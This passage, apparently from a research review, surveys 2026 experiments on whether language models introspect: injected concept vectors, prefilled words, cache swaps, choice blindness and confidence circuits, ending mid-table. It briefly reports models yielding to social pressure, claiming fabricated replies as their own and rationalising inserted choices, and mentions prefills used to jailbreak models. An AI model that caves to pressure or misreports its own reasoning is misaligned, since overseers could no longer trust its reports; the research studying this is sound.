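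When there was also an injection, the planted word improved naming more than detection at every layer in both models. At layer 35 it raised Qwen's rate of correct names from 6.1 to 23.8 percent. The largest gain in detection at any layer was from 22.7 to 34.1 percent. A model that has already detected signs of an injection can use the "Bread." in its own turn to infer the name. In that case, the model would detect the injection by observing its own state but name it by reading its own output, all in the same reply.

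Lederman and Mahowald next stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed. This is useful evidence about the "yes" as well as the name, because it rules out the direct effect on the first word that Lindsey's design allowed. Qwen's "yes" must depend on what the injection left in the cache, as in the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

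Stopping the injection reduced naming much more than detection. With injections at layer 50 and above, Qwen mentioned the concept far less often once the vector had stopped, so most of its correct names at those layers came from the vector still influencing the words it was writing. With injections at layers 20 to 40, where Qwen detects best, stopping did not significantly affect naming. The evidence for two separate mechanisms is therefore stronger for injections at high layers than at low ones.

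The position of the guess within the reply suggests the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald counted how many words into Qwen's replies each guess appeared, injecting the vector at layers 20 to 35. "Apple" and the other wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. In many replies the first token already determined whether the model claimed to detect anything. Qwen seems to give a default guess unless the vector has had time to shift it towards something else.

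By the 43rd word, the model has written 42 words under the influence of the vector, and any of them may hint at the concept. A model that names the concept correctly this late could have inferred it from its own reply, and the word counts can't show how often this happens.

Some models are better at naming the injected concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, and asks them to distinguish what they see from what they think. With a plain grey image and an injected concept, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 44.7 percent of trials. In 34.7 percent of trials, it also named the right concept as a thought, without listing it among the things it saw. When the prompt didn't ask about thoughts, leaving only the vector to influence the output, the model named the concept in just 3.3 percent of trials. The vector's direct influence on the output can't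 explain a difference that large. But among the models that followed the second prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about thoughts. Detecting an injection without identifying the concept is evidently common, but not every model behaves this way.

### One bit before the reply begins

A first token that settles yes or no can carry at most one bit of information. Usually it carries much less. Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and the model detects a share d of them with no false alarms. Its answer then gives an observer this many bits about whether there was an injection:

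I = H(d/2) − ½ · H(d)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A perfect detector provides one bit. Qwen at its best layer provides 0.34, and a model that detects 20 percent of injections provides 0.11.

Identifying one of Lindsey's 50 words takes log₂ 50 bits, or about 5.6, and identifying one of 821 takes about 9.7. A "yes" can't come close to identifying the concept, though it may give a slight clue if the model detects some concepts more readily than others. Nearly all the information about the concept must come in later tokens, when the "yes" is already in the context.

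The timing argument therefore supports self-observation much better for the "yes" than for the name. The model may write a dozen words or several dozen before it names the concept, and in Lindsey's design the injected vector is still acting. The model might already have identified the concept when it writes "Yes", since a residual stream can hold far more than one bit, but it could write the same "Yes" without having identified it.

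The first token can carry more information when the model has more answers to choose from. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked for a number from a shuffled list of concepts, the choice carried up to 1.66 bits about the content. Questions about location have yielded more. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences and injected a concept into the tokens of one of them. They compared the model's scores for the numbers 1 to 10 as its next token. With the injection at layer 2, the model picked the right sentence in up to 88 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. If its errors were spread evenly, that is about 2.4 bits from one token. The ten sentences were the same wherever the concept was injected, so the text contained no clue to the location.

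Those bits concern the location of the disturbance, which the model may find mechanically. Zou and colleagues, who also asked models to locate an injection, traced the choice of position to one or two attention heads, the units within a layer that each carry out attention separately. After an injection, these "router heads" attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected the heads to a different candidate position, the models tended to report that position instead. So the first token can give an accurate location if a few heads attend to whatever stands out, even if the model hasn't identified the concept.

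### Saying yes to almost anything

Llama 3.1 8B also shows that a plain "yes" can be misleading. Hahami and colleagues asked it whether it had detected an injected thought in a sentence. For strong injections at the lowest layer, its accuracy was 97.3 percent, after a correction for its usual preference for "no". They then used the same injections while asking factual questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Strong injections at the lowest layer shifted the detection answer towards "yes" by 3.19 logits and the factual answers by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

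The general push therefore explains all of the model's success on the yes-or-no question. The same model could locate the altered sentence, so its state did contain usable information about the injection, but its "yes" was no evidence of that.

A general push toward "yes" explains less in the larger models. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen 20 simple questions whose expected answer is "no". Qwen answered "yes" to two of them without an injection. On the other 18, injections produced very few false "yes" answers, except on the question of whether it had a special interest in fruits, where the rate was 22.7 percent. To address the complaint that counting answers can hide a push, they also used the logit lens. In trials where the models answered "no" when asked about an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On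 the simple questions, injection mostly lowered this ratio or left it about the same.

Penguins and fruit have little to do with injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald wrote controls that kept the original script but changed its subject. In one, the researcher offers to give the model hands that it can feel on half the trials. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen reported feeling hands 29 percent of the time. In another, the model has to say whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes in 16.3 percent of coherent replies at the same setting, and never without an injection.

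These rates are lower than the detection rates at the same layers, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence that some of the detection is genuine. The comparison would be more reliable in logits, since Qwen's answer about the cow is presumably more confident than its answer about its own activations.

In the control that is hardest to reconcile with self-observation, Qwen read a transcript of a researcher explaining the experiment to another AI model and had to judge whether that model had received a thought. The transcript contained no evidence either way. When a vector acted on Qwen's own activations, Qwen said yes about the other model roughly as often as about itself at many layers. At those layers, the "yes" seems to be a response to this kind of question rather than a report about Qwen.

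At some of the lower layers, Qwen answered yes much more often about itself than about the other model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they replaced "another AI model" with "yourself" in the long prompt, detection was lower there too, so length had produced much of the gap.

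They then wrote a short prompt in which Qwen had to judge whether a second speaker, called Chat, had received a thought. Qwen said "yes" about Chat considerably more often with this prompt, though often still less than it did about itself. The remaining difference supports their original reading, but they now hold it less confidently because the results depend so much on the wording. Their caution seems right, because a genuine report about oneself shouldn't disappear so easily when the prompt gets longer, although a weak signal might.

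### Odd prompts that pass for injections

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model's success rate cannot show which one it is reporting. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which only the second is true. They leave the activations alone and begin the prompt with about twenty sentences telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and must bring it up in every response.

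When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. But they also often answered "injection" on gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B gave that answer in 48.5 percent of gaslight trials, 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection, and no trials with neither.

A defender of the models could object that neither answer fits a gaslight trial. Someone has in fact forced the model's attention onto sushi, only by other means. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third answer, manipulation of the prompt. This is how Llama 3.1 70B did with one wording of it:

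| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model's choice between the two kinds of interference was close to chance. Results were similar or worse with other wordings and other models, and no model that passed the two-answer test could reliably tell injections from gaslighting.

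Still, Llama reported some kind of interference in 78 percent of trials with an injection, compared with 45 percent of trials with the gaslight text. The injection evidently had a stronger effect on the answer, even though the model could hardly identify the kind of interference.

The models don't mistake every odd text for an injection. A stray "Bread." caused no false alarms in Lederman and Mahowald's controls. Zou and colleagues replaced one of ten listed words with an unrelated one, without any injection, and their models picked out that position in about 1 to 11 percent of trials. Apparently the odd text has to be as conspicuous as twenty sentences about sushi before models mistake it for an injection.

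None of this weakens the timing argument. The "yes" in an injection trial has to come about differently from the "yes" in a gaslight trial, because only the gaslight trial puts the evidence in the prompt, where any reader can find it. Singh and colleagues have undermined the stronger claim that the model recognises tampering with its activations *as* tampering.

### Whether detection without content is introspection

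For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues also require what they call *second-order computation*. The report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal processing has been disturbed". Using the model's hidden activations to produce the report isn't enough, because everything a transformer does uses them. For example, a model uses its own activations when it classifies a film review as favourable, which nobody calls introspection.

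Singh and colleagues want to know whether a language model ever does something like reflection in programming. A reflective program uses the values in its memory, as any program does, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

Accurate reports don't establish that a system monitors itself, as one of their examples shows. In it, a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passes a threshold. Its reports could be accurate and appear in the first token, and they would depend on the state and reach the output by an internal route. Yet the rule is no more a self-monitor than a thermostat is. Passing the three-answer test wouldn't be enough either, since a model could learn to recognise the signature of an injection without representing its own states as states.

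Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, but they list some evidence that would support it. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The rest of the network should use it as information, for instance to express more doubt. It should also follow the abnormality itself when researchers separate the abnormality from a cue that usually accompanies it, such as unusually long vectors.

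Lederman and Mahowald set a lower bar, counting the detection of an injection as a kind of introspection even when the model has no idea what was injected. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people. On this reading, the model detects that something is unusual through a genuine internal signal, then makes up the content. Zou and colleagues likewise don't treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. For them, noticing an internal change is introspective as long as the report depends on that change by an internal route and the model does more than convert the change straight into a reply.

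Part of this disagreement is about what counts as self-observation. If the model only has to answer without reading its own output, then a "yes" that doesn't identify what was injected counts, as long as it depends on the injection through an internal route. Lindsey's fourth criterion requires the model to represent the state as a state, and under that criterion there is good reason for the demand made by Singh and colleagues.

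Zou and colleagues have some evidence against the threshold rule. They injected random directions of the same length as their concept vectors, at the same layer and strength. A rule based on length alone should have reacted as strongly to these as to the concept vectors. Instead, Qwen3-4B reported a position in 3.4 percent of the random-direction trials, compared with 3.3 percent with no injection. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B reported one slightly less often than with no injection.

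The comparison somewhat favours the concepts, because Zou and colleagues picked the 300 that worked best from a whole vocabulary but did not select among the random directions. It still counts heavily against a pure length detector, but it doesn't support second-order computation. A model that represented its processing as abnormal should also notice a random disturbance, and these models missed nearly all of them. They react only to certain kinds of change, which a detector can do without identifying what changed.

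### The circuit behind the default "no"

If behavioural evidence can't distinguish between these views, evidence from inside the network might. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injected concept to answering "yes". Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and looked at the last position of the prompt. The model computes the first word of its reply there, so whatever they found was active before any of the reply had been written.

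Detection and naming again behaved differently. Detection worked best when the injection was in the middle layers. To measure naming alone, the researchers prefilled the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and naming then improved as the injection moved towards the top layers. No single attention head mattered much for detection. The most important single component was the MLP at layer 45, and replacing its output with its average output in runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent.

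To see what the MLPs were doing, the researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained stand-ins that break an MLP's output into many *features*, each responding to a certain kind of input. Two groups of features mattered.

The first group, the *gates*, pushes the model toward answering "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. The leading gate does this whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it. When they held the 200 strongest gates at their normal level during an injection, detection dropped from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' reduced activity into a run without an injection, the model reported one in up to 25.1 percent of trials.

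The second group, the *evidence carriers*, contains hundreds of thousands of features, mostly in the layers just above the injection. Each has a preferred direction and becomes more active as the injection along that direction gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects, such as astronomy when the concept is *constellations*. Others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal writing. Together they suppress the gates. Switching off the carriers for the leading gate made that gate about twice as active during an injection.

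So the model answers "yes" because the injection has disabled its usual "no". The features that most directly favour "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these converge on the same gates, and much of the information about content is probably lost along the way. Naming the concept relies on another path. Holding the gates at their normal level removed about three quarters of the detections but only reduced correct naming from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Lederman and Mahowald had inferred much the same from behaviour.

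Zou and colleagues found a similar division in smaller models, using attention heads instead of MLP features. A set of 32 "gate heads" influences whether the model reports a position at all, and the router heads influence which one. Resetting the gate heads to their state without an injection made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still had the location. If the models only translated the disturbance into an answer, they wouldn't have a separate step that influences whether they report a position.

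Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that happens to favour "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detects well and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the opposite of that difference. If a single direction were responsible, the model could detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both in 23.3 percent of the pairs. This rules out the simplest mechanical version of the view that the injection itself produces the report.

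A more complicated version of the general push towards "yes" remains possible. Many of the gates respond to text in which somebody is about to answer "no" to a question, so they may support "no" on all sorts of questions. If they do, an injection that silences them would weaken denials in general, and the circuit would explain the push towards "yes" rather than be an alternative to it. Measuring the same gates while the model answers questions about penguins or cows would show whether they support "no" in general.

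The circuit appears during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the base model of Gemma, the leading gate hardly shows its usual pattern. OLMo 3.1 32B has public versions from each stage of its training, and the first version that can tell injections from controls is the one trained by direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Training on good answers alone didn't have this effect. Later training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

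The circuit provides mixed evidence of second-order computation. It combines many weak signals from different directions into one result, as a monitor of abnormality would. But the leading gate's activity follows the strength of the injection much more closely than it follows whether the model detects the injection, which is closer to the threshold rule. Some concepts, such as *monuments*, don't suppress the gate enough for the model ever to report them. Macar and colleagues find it hard to distinguish genuine introspection from a simulation of it, or even to define the difference.

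Gemma 3 27B also mistook gaslighting for an injection in nearly half of the trials. If the twenty sentences about sushi silence the same gates, the circuit responds to irregularity from any source. If the gates stay active, the model must be answering "yes" through some other process, perhaps by reading the prompt, and the circuit would be more specific to changes inside the network than the model's answers suggest.

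## Does a model consult its earlier intention or reread its answer?

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell if it meant to say a word that appears in its own reply. The model reports its intention after the word has appeared, so how early the report begins is not evidence that the model observed its own state. The relevant timing is whether the experimenter changes the model's state before or after the word appears.

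### The prefilled word

A user shows the model a sentence, such as one about an old clock, and asks what word it thinks of. Lindsey prefills the reply with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident. But a stranger reading the transcript would probably say the same, because bread has nothing to do with clocks.

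Lindsey then added the steering vector for the prefilled word over the tokens of the sentence that preceded the reply. The words of the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 said more often that it had meant the word, and it made up reasons. In one example with "bread", the model said it had meant the word, offered a bizarre explanation, and then backtracked.

The experiment used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, at five injection strengths and a range of layers. Lindsey measured the *apology rate*, the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. Replies that first claimed the word and then disowned it did not count as apologies, which may make the effect look somewhat larger. For comparison, Lindsey ran the same pairings with no vector and with the vector for a different random word.

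The apology rate fell significantly when the vector matched the prefilled word, but only within a range of layers, and it fell most slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey used the layer and vector strength that gave each model its largest drop, so some of the small drops could be due to chance.

As in the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the text doesn't change, so the effect must reach the answer through the cache. This doesn't establish what the model retrieves from the cache.

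### Moving the injection to after the word

Lindsey contrasts two ways a model could judge whether a word was its own. It could ignore its earlier computations and work out from the text what it would have said. Or it could consult a prediction of its answer that it had already computed and stored, which Lindsey calls its prior "intention". Many strategies lie in between, because later positions can attend to anything from a nearly raw token to an almost finished prediction.

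To test whether the injection's timing mattered, Lindsey applied the same vector to the user's follow-up question instead, after the word was in the reply. This did not lower the apology rate in a similar way. The table compares this result with those expected under several possible strategies.

| How the model might judge the word | Vector over the sentence, before the word | Vector over the question, after the word |
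|---|---|---|
| Recomputes its answer from the bare text | No change | Perhaps owns it more |
| Goes by whether the concept is active now | Owns it more | Owns it more |
| Consults a stored prediction of its answer | Owns it more | No change |
| Rereads a sentence whose sense the vector has altered | Owns it more | No change |
| Goes by how surprising the word was on arrival | Owns it more | No change |
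| *What Opus 4.1 did* | *Owned it more* | *No similar change* |

The earlier injection already counts against the idea that the model recomputes its answer from the text alone, since the text did not change. The later injection adds to this evidence. If the model recomputed its answer while processing the question, the bread vector would be acting on the question's tokens at the time and should tilt the result towards bread. The tilt could be small if the model recomputes its answer only after the question has ended.

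The control mainly rules out a simpler explanation, that any active thought of bread makes the word "bread" feel intended. If that were so, injecting the concept during the question should have worked at least as well. Instead, the concept has to be present before the word for the model to accept the word as its own. This evidence from order doesn't show that the model consults a stored prediction, because two other strategies in the table fit the results just as well.

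### Did the vector change the sentence instead?

Suppose the vector for *bread* made the model interpret the clock sentence as being about a clock in a bakery. If later asked whether it meant to say "bread", the model could reread the sentence, find that the word fits, and say yes without consulting any intention.

In one check, Lindsey had the model repeat the sentence with the vector in place, to make sure that the injection wasn't simply overwriting the text. But copying a sentence is a poor test of how a model understood it. A vector added halfway through the model doesn't affect the earlier layers, and Lindsey suggests that attention heads in those layers may do the copying. The model could therefore repeat the sentence about the clock correctly while its middle layers represented a bakery.

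The comparison with random concepts doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the concept has to match the word, but both explanations predict this. A vector for *trumpets* would neither create an intention to say "bread" nor make "bread" an apt response to the sentence.

The layer at which the effect peaks complicates Lindsey's reading. When Opus 4.1 answered the same request itself, it was best at naming the injected word when the vector was injected two thirds of the way through its layers, so with an injection there it must often have been about to say the word. Yet an injection at that layer was not effective at making it accept a prefilled word as its own. So the model can't simply be consulting the state that would have produced its answer.

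This may be because the check runs halfway up the network, where it can't detect a vector added at a later layer. If so, the model compares the word in its reply with something less finished than a prediction, and "intention" may be too strong a name for it. Lindsey suggests that *concordance heads* might do the checking. These would be attention heads whose queries represent the word in the reply and whose keys represent the expected word.

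A more precise test would add the vector only at the last position before the reply, where the model predicts its answer. This would leave the sentence's own activations unchanged. If the model still said it had intended the word, an altered understanding of the sentence could not be the reason.

### Swapping what the model has stored

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took a different approach with Llama 3.1 70B, first looking for an intention that the model could consult. Given an open request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the model chose far fewer topics across 50 samples than its base version did. It had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word.

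When a prefill forced it onto another topic, such as haggis, its later predictions became less certain. The measure was entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost sure to come next. It was higher after an off-topic prefill in all eight subject areas they tried, while the base model showed the reverse.

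They then told the model to answer a request and afterwards report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. After the model finished its answer but before it gave its verdict, they replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from a more specific request of the same length, such as one to describe haggis. Because the swap came after the answer, it left the activations on the answer unchanged.

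In five areas where the model reliably detected prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the other. The swap could also make the model report a prefill that had never happened, as when it had freely picked a food and the researchers swapped in the cache for the haggis request. The swap produced such false reports in all eight areas, though not with every timing of the swap.

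This result can be reconciled with Lindsey's control, in which a late intervention did little, because the two interventions alter different things. Lindsey's late vector acted on the question's tokens and left everything stored before the word unchanged, whereas the late swap rewrites that earlier record. Together the results suggest that, at least in these two cases, a model asked about its answer goes back to what it computed before the answer.

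The swap is also evidence against the idea that the model relies on a trace of surprise. If the word "haggis" had left such a trace, it would be in the activations on the answer, which the researchers did not touch, so the swap should not have changed the verdict. Asvin G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into a part along the model's representations of surprise and entropy and a remainder. The first part did not change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

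The swap doesn't show that the model consults an intention. The new keys and values come from a different question, so they change what the user appears to have asked as well as what the model planned to say. An answer that opens with "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, while an answer about pizza doesn't, so an outsider who saw the substituted question would give the same verdicts as the model. The unaltered trials are more suggestive, because the model rejected haggis even though it is a good answer to "Think of a food". To do that, the model needed some information about what it would have picked, but it could have worked this out when asked about the answer.

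### What models go by in ordinary prefills

Outside such experiments, models have many clues in the text. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues wrote 1,527 everyday either-or questions, such as "Indie games or blockbuster games?", and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

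Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text as inserted. Under the strongest prompting tested, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning. But across models, noticing an insertion had almost no correlation (0.08) with resisting it. In 28 percent of trials where the researchers wrote the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 called the text foreign but still went along with it. In 28 percent of trials where they fabricated an earlier reply, it returned to its usual preference while claiming the fabricated reply as its own.

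Detecting inserted reasoning and resisting it depend on different cues. Claude models were much better at detecting the reasoning when another model had rephrased it, but rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mostly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. Detection fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own style. In long coding transcripts, some models were more likely to claim successful ones as their own. Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake, and removing the tags changed its verdicts.

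Much of this detection may be self-interpretation, since anyone familiar with Claude's writing could use cues like these. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they can't rule out that stored predictions also contributed. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, argues that a model can judge whether a line of text is misguided without introspection, and that anyone who thinks introspection is useful has to explain what it adds to rereading. Lindsey answers that, in this case, checking against stored predictions would help a model catch prefills meant to jailbreak it. Wang and colleagues found little sign that models run such a check by default. When asked to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on it, and only rarely. This fits the finding in Llama that the comparison happens only when the model is about to give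 a verdict.

### People who defend choices they didn't make

The closest human experiment is the 2005 study of *choice blindness* by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women, then received the photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the face in their hand had, and others mentioned features it lacked.

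Researchers have since found the effect with sounds, textures, tastes and smells, and with moral and political opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found it in people who rate AI answers. Fifty participants compared pairs of answers. On four of each participant's trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. One had picked an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

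Claire Petitmengin and colleagues replied in 2013 that such results show what people do when nobody helps them introspect. They repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through recalling how they had decided. With this guidance, participants detected far more of the swaps. The researchers concluded that people can access their own decision processes with the right method. But guided recall may simply refresh a person's memory of the face they picked, which would be enough to expose the swap even without access to how they decided.

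A person who doesn't mention a swap may still have detected it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil measurements that people covertly detect some swaps they don't mention. In Wu's study, some participants who accepted the wrong answer gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though being asked about it may have helped them guess.

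The explanations are similar to those in Lindsey's experiment. A person holding the wrong photograph and a model with an injected vector both claim an outcome they did not produce and give a reason for it. Both experiments also concern a comparison between intention and outcome. *The right face at the wrong place* recounts that Johansson and Hall's group presented choice blindness as a challenge to theories that the brain routinely makes this comparison. Lindsey, by contrast, proposes a circuit in the model that makes it.

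But the card trick changes the outcome and leaves the person's intention alone, whereas Lindsey keeps the prefilled word and changes what came before it. Most people accept the new outcome, which suggests that they judge by what is in their hand. The model's verdict changes with the earlier text, which suggests that it doesn't judge by the word alone. The participants also made a real choice, while the model never produced its own answer. And two faces can look much alike, while "bread" is obviously out of place as a reply to a sentence about a clock, so the model's readiness to disown the word doesn't show that it is more self-aware than the participants.

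### Models told that they chose the other answer

Wu also ran a version of the swap on fifteen language models. Each model picked which of two answers it thought was better and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked why that one was stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. Unlike the people, the models still had their real choice in the conversation, so they only had to reread it to reject the claim.

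DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the claim rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent when its first reply contained only a letter and no reasons. Wu interprets this as a sign that models match text instead of monitoring themselves. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still corrected the claim almost every time. Removing the reasons removes the activations the model computed while writing them, so a model that consulted its cache would also have less information to use.

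Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but pushed it to change its mind, the median model gave way in 91.4 percent of trials. So when a model agrees that it did or didn't mean something, it may only be complying. Lindsey's comparison avoids this problem because the follow-up question was the same in every condition.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see that answer, but not when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. With that attribution, the model switched answers in 33.2 percent of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

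A model sometimes has no earlier choice to consult. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which two models were supposed to hold one of ten options as a secret. When nothing in the conversation had fixed the secret, their later answers were spread across all ten options. When the context stated the choice, they gave it about 99.9 percent probability. When the researchers inserted a randomly sampled option into the conversation history, the models explained it as though they had had a reason for choosing it. They recovered a real reason only when the researchers had supplied one with the choice.

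## When a model forms its confidence in an answer

Confidence is a more natural case than injected thoughts or prefilled words, because a model can rate its own answer without an experimenter first arranging its state. When a model calls an answer "highly likely" to be right, it may be retrieving an assessment it made earlier, or it may be judging the answer only once asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these cached retrieval and just-in-time computation. The Google DeepMind team used five kinds of intervention to find where in the text the assessment first appears.

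### Four positions in one prompt

Most of the experiments test Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers, on trivia questions, and it gets about 77 percent of them right. The model first answers each question. In a second run, it reads the question and its earlier answer, followed by a request to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each rating begins with a different token, so the researchers can read the model's choice from a single forward pass.

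Suppose a model was asked what a hare's nest is called and answered "form". The prompt then contains the question, the label "Answer:", the word "form", a line break, the instructions for rating, and "Confidence:". Four positions in this prompt matter. The *answer colon*, just before the answer, is where the model computes the answer's first word. The *newline* is the line break right after the answer. The token after the newline serves as a control, since it is nearly as close to the answer and can attend to all the same text. The *rating colon* ends the prompt and is where the model computes the first word of its rating.

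The request comes after the newline, so it can't affect the activations there. If those activations already encode an assessment, the model did not make it in response to the request. But the prompt begins with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which hints that somebody may want the answer checked.

### Pushing the rating up and down

Kumaran and colleagues first intervened by steering. For each position, they made a vector by subtracting the average activation for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They added it at one layer, scaled to 6 or 15 percent of the length of the residual-stream vector, which is a much smaller change than in concept injection.

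The push raised or lowered the ratings when applied at the newline, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. It also worked at the rating colon, where the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the newline or at the answer colon.

Steering alone shows that a change at the newline can affect the rating, but not that ordinary ratings come from there, because an added vector may have effects that the model's own states don't. The stronger steering also pushed activations slightly outside the normal range, although Kumaran and colleagues say their interventions stay within it. The steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the originals (1 means the same direction), whereas the similarity between trials is normally 0.998 to 1. The control is more reassuring, since an equally large disturbance one token later had no effect.

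### Removing the answer and restoring one position

Activation patching avoids this problem by using states from the model's own runs. The researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the input vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. The model could no longer tell what the answer was, and its ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer, leaving the rest of the run corrupted, and measured

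recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the average rating under that condition. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered −1.4 percent, which is effectively nothing. If the rating had fallen from 0.9 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3 percent would bring it back to about 0.26. Restoring the rating colon in late layers recovered nearly everything, but that is unsurprising, because the model computes the rating there.

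The newline's ordinary state therefore contains enough information to restore part of the rating, but that information could be a copy of the answer. If the newline carried the word "form", a later position could use it to judge the answer, and patching would restore some confidence even though the newline contained no assessment of the answer.

Unlike patching, which tests whether a position is sufficient, ablation tests whether it is necessary. The researchers left the answer unchanged and replaced the activations at a single position with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. Ablating the newline partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25, but ablating the control position did not.

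Ablation can miss a position that matters, because another position may hold the same information. This seems to have happened with Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Restoring its newline brought back much of the lost confidence, but ablating the newline had no effect. Information about the coming rating had built up over the written reasoning, and it was about as easy to decode at the last token of the reasoning as at the newline.

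### Swapping states between questions

To test whether the newline activations held an assessment of the answer or only a copy of it, the researchers moved them from one question to another. They used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence trials as recipients and matched each with donors of similar length. If the activations held only the content of the answer, replacing them with a donor's should disrupt the rating by about the same amount whether the donor's rating had been high or low.

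Swaps from low-confidence donor trials lowered high ratings, and swaps from high-confidence donor trials raised low ones. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between trials of similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26, and swaps at the control position did not produce it. The recipient's own question and answer were still in the prompt, so this is the best evidence that the newline contains something like an assessment.

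A swap can't show whether the model judged its answer or only registered that the subject was unfamiliar. An answer rated "No chance" probably concerns a more obscure subject than one rated "Almost certain", and a signal that the subject is unfamiliar would also carry over to the new question and lower the rating.

### Cutting the paths between positions

The remaining intervention, attention blocking, tests how the information moves between positions. The researchers set the attention from one position to another to zero, which stopped information from passing directly between them in the affected layers. They used the long prompt with ten named ratings and a short one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often blocking changed the first token of the rating.

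| Prompt | Blocked path | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
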